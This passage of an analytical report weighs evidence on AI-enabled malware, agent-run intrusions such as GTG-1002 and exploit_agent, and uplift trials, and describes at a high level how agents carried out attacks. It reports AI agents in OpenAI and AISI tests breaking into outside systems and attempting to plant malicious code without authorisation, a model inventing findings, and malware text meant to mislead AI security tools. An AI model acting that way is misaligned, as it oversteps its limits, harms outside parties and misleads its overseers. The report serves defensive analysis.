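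The researchers then searched the company's telemetry for the 405 hashes. Only 12 of them (3%) appeared on customers' computers, and all 12 triggered an alert. Unit 42 says the other 97% or so exist only in sandboxes, on VirusTotal and in other research or testing settings. Between 15 and 20 hashes, however, turned up in files that customers' firewalls and security software had forwarded for analysis, and counting those would lower the figure to about 95% or 96%.

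Demonstrations were the largest group of samples that never reached a customer. Many targeted only the computer they ran on or private test networks, and kept detailed logging on, which a working criminal would turn off. Other samples came from companies testing their defences, which often uploaded the same file several times within a short period. The rest were ordinary malware that used the name of an AI product as bait.

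The 12 samples on customers' computers belonged to five families, and their links to AI vary a great deal:

| Family | Samples | Link to AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FunkSec ransomware | 8 | Several research groups think a model wrote part of it |
| Recipe Lister, a fake recipe app | 1 | Unit 42 classes it as a "trojanized AI application" |
| Oyster backdoor | 1 | Unit 42 says attackers use AI to write delivery code of this kind |
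| Rhadamanthys, which steals data | 1 | Earlier reporting placed it in an AI-enabled chain of infection |
| Fake part of a Chinese antivirus product | 1 | It arrived alongside AI-branded bait |

(Unit 42's text mentions seven FunkSec variants, but its list has eight, and only eight brings the total to 12.)

FunkSec is the only family in the study with evidence from the program itself that AI helped to write it. Part of this evidence is that the developer produced seven builds in six days, which is weak support because a developer can make a new build after changing one line. Recipe Lister was by far the most widespread sample, reaching more than 50 organisations, but the study doesn't say that a model wrote any of it.

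Unit 42 concludes that AI "changes how the code is authored, not how it executes", and that existing products catch AI-enabled malware in the same way as any other. That is plausible for the 12 samples on customers' computers, but Unit 42 doesn't describe any of them as querying a model while running, so they can't show whether malware that does would behave differently on a real computer. The perfect detection record also covers only five families. A product that caught 55% of families would catch all five about 5% of the time.

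A bigger problem is that the study's data is old. Unit 42 published the study in August 2026, but its telemetry from customers' computers covers December 2024 to June 2025, so it could not include any sample created later. The collection includes ransomware that uses a language model, and the first publicly known example of that dates from August 2025, so some of the 405 samples were probably too new to be among the 12. If half were too new, excluding them would raise the share that reached customers from about 3% to about 6%. The telemetry also predates the much stronger models of 2026, so the study provides no evidence about them.

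Searching by hash creates a further bias. Huntress's script was a one-off, and a program that rewrites itself has a new hash each time, so Unit 42's search would miss both unless somebody had already collected that exact version. The study also lacks a comparison with ordinary malware. SecurityWeek summarized the finding as *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*, but nobody can say whether 3% is low without knowing what share of conventional samples reach customers.

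Palo Alto Networks sells the products that the study praises, and the study recommends them at the beginning and end. This doesn't make the numbers wrong. The finding that most "AI malware" in public collections is demonstration, testing or branding seems sound, and it is the finding least likely to help sales. The claim that the company's products stopped everything deserves more suspicion.

In the same week, Gadget's *AI advances malware threat* (2026) reported that experts at Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, think language models are generating substantial portions of malware. Both companies could be right if attackers write a lot of ordinary malware with AI while the samples that analysts label as AI malware remain mostly experiments.

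### The families Google has tracked

Google has followed individual families of AI-enabled malware since 2025, and it usually states whether it has seen anyone use them.

| Family | What the model does | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PROMPTFLUX | Rewrites the malware's own code | Experimental |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Writes commands that collect files and system information | In use against Ukraine |
| QUIETVAULT | Searches an infected computer for more passwords and keys | In use |
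| HONESTCUE | Writes the code that fetches further malware | Proof of concept |
| PROMPTSPY | Reads a phone's screen and decides where to tap | Unclear |

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) announced a "new operational phase" in which attackers were deploying AI-enabled malware. One of its two main examples, PROMPTFLUX, was meant to evade antivirus products by having Google's Gemini model rewrite its code, every hour in one version. But the malware's author had disabled the part that would have updated the program, and Google found that PROMPTFLUX could not yet break into any system.

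APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. Google says this was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in a live operation. Ukraine's computer emergency team had reported the same program in July 2025 as LAMEHUG. The model only wrote short commands for gathering documents and details about the computer. A competent programmer could have put these commands into the malware in advance.

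Google's list also included FRUITSHELL, which attackers had used in operations. It contains text meant to mislead AI security tools that examine it, but it doesn't use AI itself.

The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes another piece of malware, HONESTCUE, and judges that one person or a small group was still testing it, because a single VirusTotal user had uploaded many slightly different versions. Google also said it had not seen state-backed groups achieve "breakthrough capabilities" with AI.

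In May, Google's main example of a shift towards autonomous malware was PROMPTSPY, which runs on Android phones. ESET, the antivirus company that discovered it, found that it used Gemini only to keep itself from being closed. The steps for this differ between phones, so a fixed script often fails, and a model that can read the screen is useful. PROMPTSPY is therefore a better example than PROMPTSTEAL of how AI can help malware.

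ESET and Google disagree about how adaptable PROMPTSPY is. ESET says the instructions it sends to the model are fixed. Google thinks it was designed to accept other goals, because it stores the goal separately from the rest of the instructions. It is also unclear whether PROMPTSPY has been used in attacks. ESET had not seen it on any customer's device and thought it might be a proof of concept, but also found a website that had probably distributed it to people in Argentina.

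The company that runs a commercial model can cut off malware that consults it, which may help explain why so few such families are in use. Google says it disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSPY. CANFAIL and a similar program, LONGSTREAM, avoid this risk because their developers used AI in advance to write harmless-looking filler. Attackers have used both programs in Ukraine, so this method has more evidence of use than malware that consults a model while running.

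CLOSEDQUORUM, a newer program, hands more decisions to AI. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes this Windows malware, which Talos found with CAIRN and calls "fully autonomous". It queries four commercial models for its next action and follows the majority. The models choose from a short, fixed list of actions, including stealing data and keeping the malware running, so they have less freedom than "fully autonomous" suggests. Voting is also a limited form of cooperation, and it didn't help the agents in David and Gervais's tests.

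CLOSEDQUORUM's design removes the need for an operator's own server, which defenders often trace and block. Establishing whether it works against real victims "takes rather more investigation" than finding AI in the file, according to the description of *Your AI Malware Experiments Are Showing*, an episode of the group's podcast, Beers with Talos.

### PromptLock, a prototype taken for a threat

On 26 August 2025, ESET announced that it had discovered the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. The program used an open-weight OpenAI model to write code that searched a computer, copied files and encrypted them. ESET had found it on VirusTotal and knew only that somebody in the United States had uploaded it.

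The uploaders were researchers at New York University. Md Raz, a doctoral student on the project, told CyberScoop that the team had put its prototype on VirusTotal during final testing (*NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed 'PromptLock'*). *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), the team's paper, says that under controlled conditions the prototype could carry out an attack from searching the computer to writing the ransom note. The prototype could not spread through a network or stay on a computer for long, and it lacked advanced ways to avoid detection. The university says the prototype won't work outside a laboratory.

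Later accounts overstate ESET's mistake. NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* says analysts mistook the prototype for real malware, and CyberScoop says ESET claimed to have found it "in the wild", or circulating among real attackers. But Infosecurity Magazine, reporting on the original announcement, noted that ESET had not seen PromptLock in any attack and thought it was a proof of concept or unfinished work. ESET was right about that but didn't know who had made it.

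NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says ESET learned where PromptLock came from two days after announcing it. ESET (2025) dates its correction to 3 September, eight days after the announcement, but the company may have learned of the origin before it published the correction. ESET still maintains that PromptLock is the first known AI-powered ransomware, which is defensible if the term covers prototypes.

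The confusion came mostly from the word "discovered" and from a headline that was easier to repeat than the caveat below it. Raz said the coverage was widespread because people had the impression that PromptLock was in circulation. The prototype also inflates sample counts, because ESET lists seven PromptLock files, each with its own hash, and one university project can therefore look like seven pieces of AI malware. In November, two months after the researchers had come forward, Google listed PromptLock as one of five malware families with novel AI capabilities, although it labeled PromptLock experimental.

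PromptLock also complicates Unit 42's reassuring conclusion. Raz said that none of the major antivirus products on VirusTotal had flagged the prototype. Those scans mostly examine a file without running it, so a product that monitors behaviour might still have stopped PromptLock. Even so, a clean VirusTotal result is weak evidence that a file is harmless.

### AI use that leaves no sample

Much of what attackers do with AI never becomes part of a malicious file. Google has observed state-backed groups using Gemini to research targets, translate messages, study known vulnerabilities and fix bugs in their code. An analyst examining the resulting malware would probably find no trace of this use. If a group ran an open model on its own computers, Google would not see the use either.

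Talos found another source of evidence on attackers' own machines, where AI coding tools had automatically saved the attackers' conversations with them. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses these records. Some attackers were writing malware, but others were using AI to expand their criminal operations or search for vulnerabilities. Skilled attackers got much more out of the models than beginners did. Researchers have these records only because the attackers failed to protect or delete them, so this evidence too overrepresents careless people.

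An AI-run operation that uses no malware may leave no unusual file. Even when a model writes new code during an attack, that code may exist only in the computer's memory and vanish when the program stops. Investigators then have to reconstruct what happened from records of the intrusion.

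## Investigations of real intrusions

Investigators usually see an AI-run operation from one of two sides. An AI company can read what an attacker asked its model to do but sees little of the victim's network. A security company may see the victim's network, or a server the attacker left open to the internet, but often has to infer what the model did. Most disagreement about the published cases is over how much the AI decided for itself.

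### An espionage campaign in 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected someone using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and chemical manufacturers, and Anthropic confirmed a few successful intrusions. Anthropic investigated for ten days, closing accounts as it found them and notifying victims and the authorities.

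People chose the targets and misled Claude about the purpose of the work. Groups of Claude agents then searched the targets' systems for weaknesses, broke in, tried stolen passwords on other machines and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. People decided when to move from searching to breaking in, whether to use the stolen passwords and which data to take. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work in the intrusions.

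Anthropic bases this estimate on the volume, speed and pattern of the requests, which reached several per second at the peak. No person could have typed them that fast, but the speed is weaker evidence about who was making the decisions, because ordinary scanning programs also send many requests per second. Anthropic could presumably read the sessions too, which would be much better evidence, but it didn't publish them or explain how it counted the work.

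Anthropic gives two examples of how long people and AI spent on a task. In one, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, and a person took two to ten minutes to review and approve the work. In the other, Claude took two to six hours to extract and analyse a database, and a person took five to 20 minutes. If the shorter human times went with the shorter AI times, and the longer with the longer, the person accounted for 3 to 5% of the total time, so removing the person would barely have sped up an intrusion.

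It would have mattered more for the number of intrusions. At these rates, one person could approve the work on about 18 to 30 intrusions at once, if no two requests arrived together. The real number was probably lower, because somebody also had to check Claude's results. Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The admission is fairly credible, since a company has little to gain from inventing faults in its own product.

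Outside security researchers doubted the account when it appeared, mainly because they could check little of it. Anthropic named no victims, which is normal. It also published no technical indicators, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other companies could look for in their own records. That omission is harder to defend. However, Anthropic says it shared information with the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations, so some outsiders may have been able to check more.

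Another reason for doubt is that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source security testing programs. These already automate scanning and password testing, so part of the 80 to 90% may be work that nobody would have done by hand. Anthropic says the case "likely reflects consistent patterns" across the most advanced models, though it can see only how people use Claude.

These objections are more about how much the AI contributed than whether the campaign happened. Even on a sceptical reading, a lot had changed since February 2024, when DFRLab found no evidence of attackers using AI autonomously. The group wrote hardly any malware of its own, so the campaign is much better evidence for the second candidate inflection point, cooperating malicious AI agents, than for AI-generated malware.

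### Credential theft in under six hours

In September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that a criminal had used a team of agents to build and launch a large credential theft operation in less than six hours. According to CyberInsider, the attacker broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of the year and gave the agents their instructions. The agents then managed scans for vulnerable systems, collected passwords and access keys, and fixed errors without continuous human input. The attacker stole thousands of credentials belonging to third parties.

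Google draws on investigations by Mandiant, its incident response unit, and on its own tracking of attackers and activity on its platforms. Because the agents ran on the victim's infrastructure, the investigators probably had better records than they would have had from outside. Google's analysts said that the techniques were already known, and that the case was significant because of the agents' speed and independence.

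The six-hour figure covers building and launching the operation, so it doesn't show how long the theft took. It is also hard to interpret without knowing how long a competent criminal would need with ordinary tools. The number of credentials is only a rough guide to harm, because some may have expired and others may never be used.

Google also found an exposed server running another agent system, which had organised and checked more than 23,800 stolen passwords, keys and similar secrets. A China-linked espionage group tried to build an agent that could study a target and choose its next action, but Google saw no sign that the group succeeded. Published accounts seldom include such failures.

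Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware case in which agents carried out even more of the attack. The attacker got into a company's network and used agents to map it, search its code for passwords and take control of important accounts, all in less than ten hours. The attacker set the objectives and made the important decisions, while the agents executed the steps, shared results and changed plans when something failed. One of the company's security controls stopped the agents from planting hidden access in its cloud configuration.

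Unit 42 estimates that human operators would normally have needed about two weeks. If that means ten eight-hour working days, the attack was more than eight times as fast, but this compares a measured time with an estimate. Some of the evidence for AI's role comes from the attacker, who told Unit 42 about the agents during extortion negotiations and had an obvious reason to exaggerate the threat. Unit 42 also has independent evidence, including calls to several AI models and custom scripts that it thinks AI wrote, so the general account is probably right.

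### From a published fix to a break-in

In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported a system it calls exploit_agent. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, explains that the system examines security updates for popular web software, works out which flaws they fix, and writes and runs exploits for those flaws. Its operator had connected it to several language models and left it on an exposed server. Victim data on the same server suggests that the operator was mainly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

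*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google's analysts believe nobody intervened at any stage of the intrusion. Google inferred from comments in the code that the operator spoke Russian, but it didn't name a group or a state. Such comments are weak evidence of an operator's identity, because someone else may have written the code.

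The server is good evidence that somebody built the system and attacked real websites. It is weaker evidence that exploit_agent broke into them, because the server also held scripts for guessing passwords and controlling hacked websites, and some of the stolen data could have been taken with those scripts. Logs linking a particular theft to exploit_agent would settle the question.

Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, said in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) that this was the first example Google had identified of an attacker using language models to automate finding a flaw, writing the exploit and using it to get into organisations. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, described the system more cautiously, as "set up to go from a published security fix to an attempted break-in". An attempted break-in would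 show that the process was automated, but not that it succeeded.

Either way, the system doesn't meet the standard in Mercer and Watson's 2024 question, which concerned unpublished flaws and state-of-the-art defences. The system starts from a published fix and works only against websites that haven't installed it. Riley also reports that agents running without restrictions leave many traces, which for now makes them easier to detect. This fits Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra had barely improved at evasion.

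A system like exploit_agent is dangerous mainly because it leaves defenders less time to install updates. Attacks on print management software from the Australian company PaperCut show how short that time has become. In late August 2026, attackers combined two flaws in the software that were still zero-days. Within a day of the flaws becoming public, security researchers had used language models to produce working exploits. Four days after disclosure, GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across the internet, was tracking a separate campaign that probably used AI-written exploits. It hit hundreds of organisations, and in one intrusion the attackers gained administrator rights over the victim's network within minutes.

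If researchers could produce an exploit in a day, writing one was probably not what delayed the attackers until the fourth. They also had to find vulnerable organisations, and Information Age reports that they used language models to compile target lists too. An AI that writes exploits faster would have saved them about a day at most.

### Agents that take over after the break-in

Other attackers break in themselves and leave the rest to agents. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes campaigns tracked by Unit 42 in which agents used standard tools and left distinctive traces. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) reports more than ten such campaigns between July and September 2026, against targets in government, logistics, hospitality, manufacturing, agriculture and education. In every case, the attacker got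 in through a vulnerable web application and installed a web shell, a small program that accepts commands from outside, before an AI agent took over.

In one attack, the agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes of activity, starting from the hacked web application and mapping the victim's cloud systems, website and databases. It averaged one command every 10.5 seconds. Unit 42 measured a median gap of 23.9 seconds when a person was in control. A mean and a median aren't strictly comparable, but the agent was probably at least twice as fast.

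However, the agents seem to have been idle most of the time. The 140 minutes were spread over two days. Another campaign lasted 12 days and involved more than 8,000 commands, which would take about 23 hours at the first agent's pace, or 8% of the campaign. The agents may have been waiting for instructions, or the attackers may have used them only for certain tasks. An agent that works much faster than a person doesn't necessarily make the whole attack much shorter.

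The distinctive traces included section headings and notes on the agent's reasoning in the scripts it wrote. These are better evidence of AI than speed alone, because ordinary automated programs can also be fast but wouldn't be expected to include such explanations. The traces don't show how much a person told the agent to do, because the agent can explain a step at length whether it chose the step or its operator requested it.

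Dekel and Fakterman's finding about standard tools matches the earlier cases. GTG-1002 used open-source testing programs, the credential thief used known techniques, and the ransomware attacker did not need a zero-day. Otto reports that Google also saw attackers use open-source agent software against an American aerospace organisation and organisations across Asia. If the agents' advantage comes from running ordinary tools quickly, counting new kinds of malware will not measure most of that advantage.

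### Two accidents during testing

In July 2026, AI agents also attacked outside systems without any attacker telling them to. In the larger accident, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for answers to their test problems. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports about 17,600 recovered agent actions over roughly four and a half days. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

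The other accident happened at AISI. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5. Most were part of one agent's sustained attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. AISI was unsure whether the agent knew that its targets were real. In October, AISI published a follow-up on why Mythos 5 attempted the attack.

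Both accidents involved cooperation that nobody had arranged. OpenAI had intended its agents to work separately, but they exchanged messages, divided the work and adopted goals from one another. At AISI, one agent offered to collaborate with others, and later agents used accounts and files it had left behind. AISI's runs were therefore not independent, so 10 in 122 is a poor estimate of how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere.

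The accidents show that agents can form a team without an operator planning one, which laboratory comparisons of ready-made teams don't test. They provide less evidence that the team was effective. OpenAI thinks pooling their work made the agents much more capable than any one of them would have been alone. But there was no comparison with agents working alone, some agents disrupted others' work, and the intrusion didn't improve the agents' test scores.

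### Why there are so many "firsts"

Four days before Google announced its first such case, Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) described agents that had breached organisations "autonomously". In July, Fortune (2026) called the Hugging Face accident the "first significant autonomous AI hack". In 2025, Anthropic had reported what it claimed was the first documented attack carried out at scale largely without human intervention. These claims don't necessarily contradict each other, because each uses a different idea of autonomy.

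| Definition of autonomy | An early case that meets it |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody intervenes after the attack starts | The WannaCry worm, 2017 |
| AI carries out most of the steps | GTG-1002, 2025 |
| AI chooses a target and breaks in without anyone ordering it to | OpenAI's agents, July 2026 |
| An attacker's AI finds a flaw, writes an exploit and breaks in without approval | exploit_agent, November 2026 |
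| An attacker's AI also chooses the victims and decides what to steal | None of these cases |

WannaCry spread by itself once its makers released it, so full automation can't be what was new in 2026, despite the headlines. WannaCry's makers gave it a fixed exploit, whereas exploit_agent has to produce one for each flaw. Defenders can stop a fixed exploit by repairing one flaw, but an attacker's AI that writes new exploits can move on to another.

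Google's claim also covers only attackers, because Vanderlee's wording refers to a "threat actor", meaning a person or group with malicious intent. This excludes OpenAI's agents, which found and exploited unknown flaws and broke into another company's systems in July without anyone approving the steps. The restriction is reasonable for counting crimes but less reasonable for assessing capability, because agents that can do this by accident can presumably do it on purpose.

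CyberInsider reported that, as of September, Google had not seen attackers run a fully autonomous process that finds and exploits zero-days. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* reported more broadly that Google had not seen any fully autonomous, end-to-end attack. The November finding overturns the broader statement but not the narrower one, because exploit_agent used flaws that the software makers had already fixed rather than zero-days.

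The percentage of steps an AI performs doesn't measure how much control a person has given up, so it can't resolve the dispute. If a person makes five decisions and an agent runs 45 commands, the AI has done 90% of the steps. If a clumsier agent needs 495 commands for the same job, the AI has done 99%, although the person still makes the same five decisions. Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90% therefore can't be compared with another company's unless both count steps in the same way.

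Neither GTG-1002's agents nor exploit_agent were clearly more autonomous overall, because the attackers delegated different decisions. GTG-1002's agents handled more stages, including sorting the stolen data, but their operators chose the targets and approved important steps. The person behind exploit_agent let it break in without approval, which made it more autonomous at that stage, but there is less evidence of what happened afterwards.

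Google also calls its finding a "critical inflection point", according to Otto. This is defensible if the term means a threshold, since attackers have now automated something they previously had to supervise, but one server isn't enough evidence to show that risk is rising faster than its earlier trend. The NCSC's forecast about fully automated advanced attacks still holds, but only because noisy attacks on unpatched websites probably don't count as advanced.

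### Which intrusions become public

Several of these cases became known because attackers made mistakes. Google found both exploit_agent and the system with 23,800 secrets on exposed servers. In another campaign from 2026, Unit 42 could study the attacker's whole operation because the agent had accidentally made its own files public. Case reports, like malware samples, therefore overrepresent careless attackers.

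Published cases can give a distorted comparison when some kinds of intrusion are easier to discover than others. Suppose investigators discover half of all noisy operations and a tenth of all quiet ones. If they report ten noisy cases and two quiet ones, there were 20 of each. Nobody knows the actual discovery rates, and they probably change as companies get better at recognising agents. A rise in published cases could therefore reflect more attacks, better detection or more interest in publishing.

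Each investigator also has only part of the evidence. For example, exploit_agent used both commercial models and models running on its operator's own computers, so no AI company would have a complete record of its activity. An intrusion may not appear in anyone's data if the victim deals with it privately or never notices it.

All three companies have products to sell. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) promoted Google's AI defence service on the same day as the company's November report. Unit 42 ends its account of the ransomware case by recommending its own service, and Anthropic argues that the abilities that make Claude useful to attackers also make it "crucial for cyber defense". These interests probably affect which cases the companies publish and how readily they use words such as "first" and "autonomous".

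Statements that go against a company's own interests deserve extra weight. Examples are Anthropic's account of Claude inventing results and Google's remark that autonomous agents are easier to detect. In an interview about Unit 42's findings, Piazza told IT Brew that AI attacks were still rare. Several dramatic cases in the same month do not necessarily mean that such attacks are common.

The largest gap in the evidence is information about failed attacks. Anthropic is unusual in giving both the number of targets and a rough number of successes, "a handful". If that means five, the group broke into about 17% of its targets. Reports on the other cases mostly give counts of commands, credentials or victims, which don't show how many attempts failed. Attacks that fail early, such as when an agent gives up at the first website, may never be investigated.

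AI-written exploits may fail very often. After the developers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most of them didn't work and that AI had probably written them. This doesn't show that attackers using AI usually fail, since anyone can post a broken exploit and an attacker needs only one that works. But anyone who looked only at successful intrusions would greatly overestimate how reliable AI-written exploits are.

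Case reports also can't show what the attackers would have done without AI. GTG-1002 was a well-funded state group that might have broken into the same organisations by hand, perhaps over several months. The ransomware attacker's agents found passwords that the victim had left in its own code. A person could have found those too, though probably not while carrying out the rest of the attack in the same ten hours.

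## Studies of how attackers adopt AI and how much it helps them

Researchers have estimated how much AI helps with hacking by giving people the same task with and without it. They have also studied who adopts AI and who gives up on it by looking at what members of criminal forums use, buy and complain about.

### Why attackers may not use a capable model

A capable model changes the threat only if attackers trust it, can afford it, can get access to it and prefer it to what already works. The last condition is probably the hardest to meet among ordinary criminals. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) found that cybercrime already relies on ready-made scripts, templates and exploits, which people sell, or give away once these tools become less effective. A beginner who has a working script gains little from a model that might write another one. Technical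 skill also matters less to these businesses than administration, managing customers and turning stolen assets into cash.

AI companies make access difficult by building in refusals and closing accounts. Forum members complained that from late 2024 workarounds became hard to find and most stopped working within a week. Open models don't have this problem, but members found them slow, demanding on hardware and much less useful. That criticism of open models may be out of date, since the best ones are now only months behind the closed models.

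Cost and usage limits affect even lawful professionals. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 167 people with experience of penetration testing, attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Of the 159 who used AI for this, 48% said limits on resources or service held them back, while 37% cited capability or reliability.

Attackers also have to trust whoever supplies the model. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) describes an illicit reselling service whose operator can see every customer's prompts. A criminal who uses such a service to plan an attack gives the operator evidence of it.

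### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial measures how much better people do at a task with AI. Researchers recruit participants, sort them by skill and give a random subset access to AI, because people who choose to use AI may already be better or worse at the task than those who don't. The control group can normally still use search engines and other ordinary resources, because the trial measures what AI adds to them. DFRLab made this comparison in June 2023 by having people with different amounts of hacking experience complete cyber war games using either ChatGPT or search engines.

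*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial with 153 participants, shows how much control a good design requires. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before the researchers assigned them to groups; otherwise, the trial might have measured unfamiliarity with the tools. The researchers then blocked the control group's access to language models on its devices and the network. Some of that group would probably have used AI if they hadn't.

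Uplift can mean the success rate with AI minus the rate without it, or the first rate divided by the second. The two measures can rank groups differently. Suppose AI raises novices' success rate from 2% to 8% and experts' from 40% to 70%. Novices have the larger ratio (4 against 1.75), but experts have the larger difference (30 percentage points against 6). The number of additional successful attackers also depends on the size of each group. With 10,000 novices and 500 experts, AI would add 600 successful novices and 150 successful experts.

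### The cyber trials

Few such trials have tested hacking. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists nine public evaluations of AI's help with harmful tasks, and only one, by Meta, concerns cybersecurity. Meta had 62 internal volunteers attempt a challenge with and without AI, and found no significant difference.

RAND, an American research institute, ran a larger trial for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Half of the 157 participants had access to AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Participants attempted three attack chains, each a sequence of steps that makes up a complete attack. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among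 people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

Most of these differences were not statistically significant, but that is weak evidence that AI didn't help. If half the participants were novices, with 39 in each group, and AI raised their completion rate from 20% to 38%, a trial of that size would find a significant difference only about 43% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend designing trials to have a 95% chance of detecting an effect that matters. In this example, that would take about 320 novices, 160 in each group, which is twice as many people as RAND had in total.

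AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think it mainly gave them basic skills and the motivation to continue, rather than a steady advantage throughout. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though these differences weren't significant either. The speed comparison includes only people who finished, so if AI enabled some weaker novices to finish slowly, the comparison would understate how much time AI saved the others.

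The RAND trial was out of date within four weeks of appearing. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, running on models available in April 2026, solved every one of the same challenges in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The researchers gave it simple instructions that required no knowledge of hacking and intervened only when a process got stuck.

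The study tested agents rather than running a second trial with novices, so the claim in its title is an inference. That inference is fairly safe for these challenges, because someone who can install the software has little left to do. However, one model used progress that another had already made, so not every result came from a fresh start. The targets were also passive, a limitation that Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge.

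Yu and colleagues provide the best evidence on people working with agents. They formed 20 pairs of participants, matched mainly on penetration-testing experience, and randomly gave one member of each pair an AI agent. Everyone had eight hours to attack the same practice network. Participants with AI averaged 65.95 points, compared with 26.75 for those without, and scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. But a participant without AI got the highest score, 158.

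AI also made people more likely to attack systems they had no permission to test. Fifteen of the 20 participants with AI did so at least once, compared with two of the 20 without. This is mainly a problem for lawful testers, since criminals act without permission anyway, but stray actions could also make an intruder easier to notice.

### Do novices or experts gain more?

RAND's results suggest that novices gain more from AI, but a large hacking contest suggests the opposite. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a three-day event run by the training company Hack The Box, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams became considerably more productive with AI, while less skilled teams did worse. The teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the weaker teams that used it may have differed in other ways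 from those that didn't.

Task difficulty could explain much of the disagreement. Experts often succeed at easy tasks without help, so AI can improve their results only a little. On a hard task, a novice may fail even with AI, while an expert can correct the AI's mistakes and finish. RAND found its clearest difference on its easiest chain, where novices had the most to gain.

This explanation also implies that whether novices or experts gain more will change as models improve. If an agent can do the whole task by itself, both groups will succeed, and novices will gain more because they started lower. Sperisen and colleagues' result suggests this has already happened for RAND's challenges. It has probably not happened for attacks on well-defended organisations, where somebody still has to notice when the agent is wrong.

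*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one novice who used an AI agent for almost a year and compared the results with those of 29 earlier contest entrants. Such a study can describe how a beginner learns to use the tools, but one person's results can't show how much AI helps beginners in general.

### Evaluating the person and the model together

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that evaluators should measure what a person and a model can do together, because a test of the model alone doesn't show what a determined user could achieve with it. They propose comparing people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. They define uplift as

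U = (people with AI) / (people alone)

and synergy as

S = (people with AI) / (the better of people alone and AI alone).

If U is above 1, AI helps people. If S is also above 1, people and AI together do better than either does alone. Unless a study also tests the model alone, a good result for people with AI might only mean that they passed on the model's answers.

Yu and colleagues also ran their agent by itself, so their experiment has all three conditions:

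| Result | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Average number of security findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Runs with a finding on the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 0 of 1 |

The scores give a U of about 2.5 and an S of about 0.87, so AI helped people a great deal, but the agent scored higher without them. People and the agent together appear much better at gaining access to the internal network than either alone, and that access would probably matter more to an attacker than a long list of minor findings. But the agent had only one run, and an agent with a 50% chance of getting in would fail a single run half the time. Yu and colleagues' claim that people and AI get further together is therefore plausible but not well established.

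The ratio U has its own weaknesses. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, as an example, looking for effects of at least U = 5. But if 30% of people can complete a task unaided, U can't exceed 3.3, even if everyone succeeds with AI. If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody succeeds with it, U is infinite, which they treat as a sign that AI has created a new ability. In a small trial, this could easily be a false alarm. If the two groups are the same size, AI makes no difference and only one participant succeeds, there is a 50% chance that this person was in the AI group.

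### Why there are so few trials

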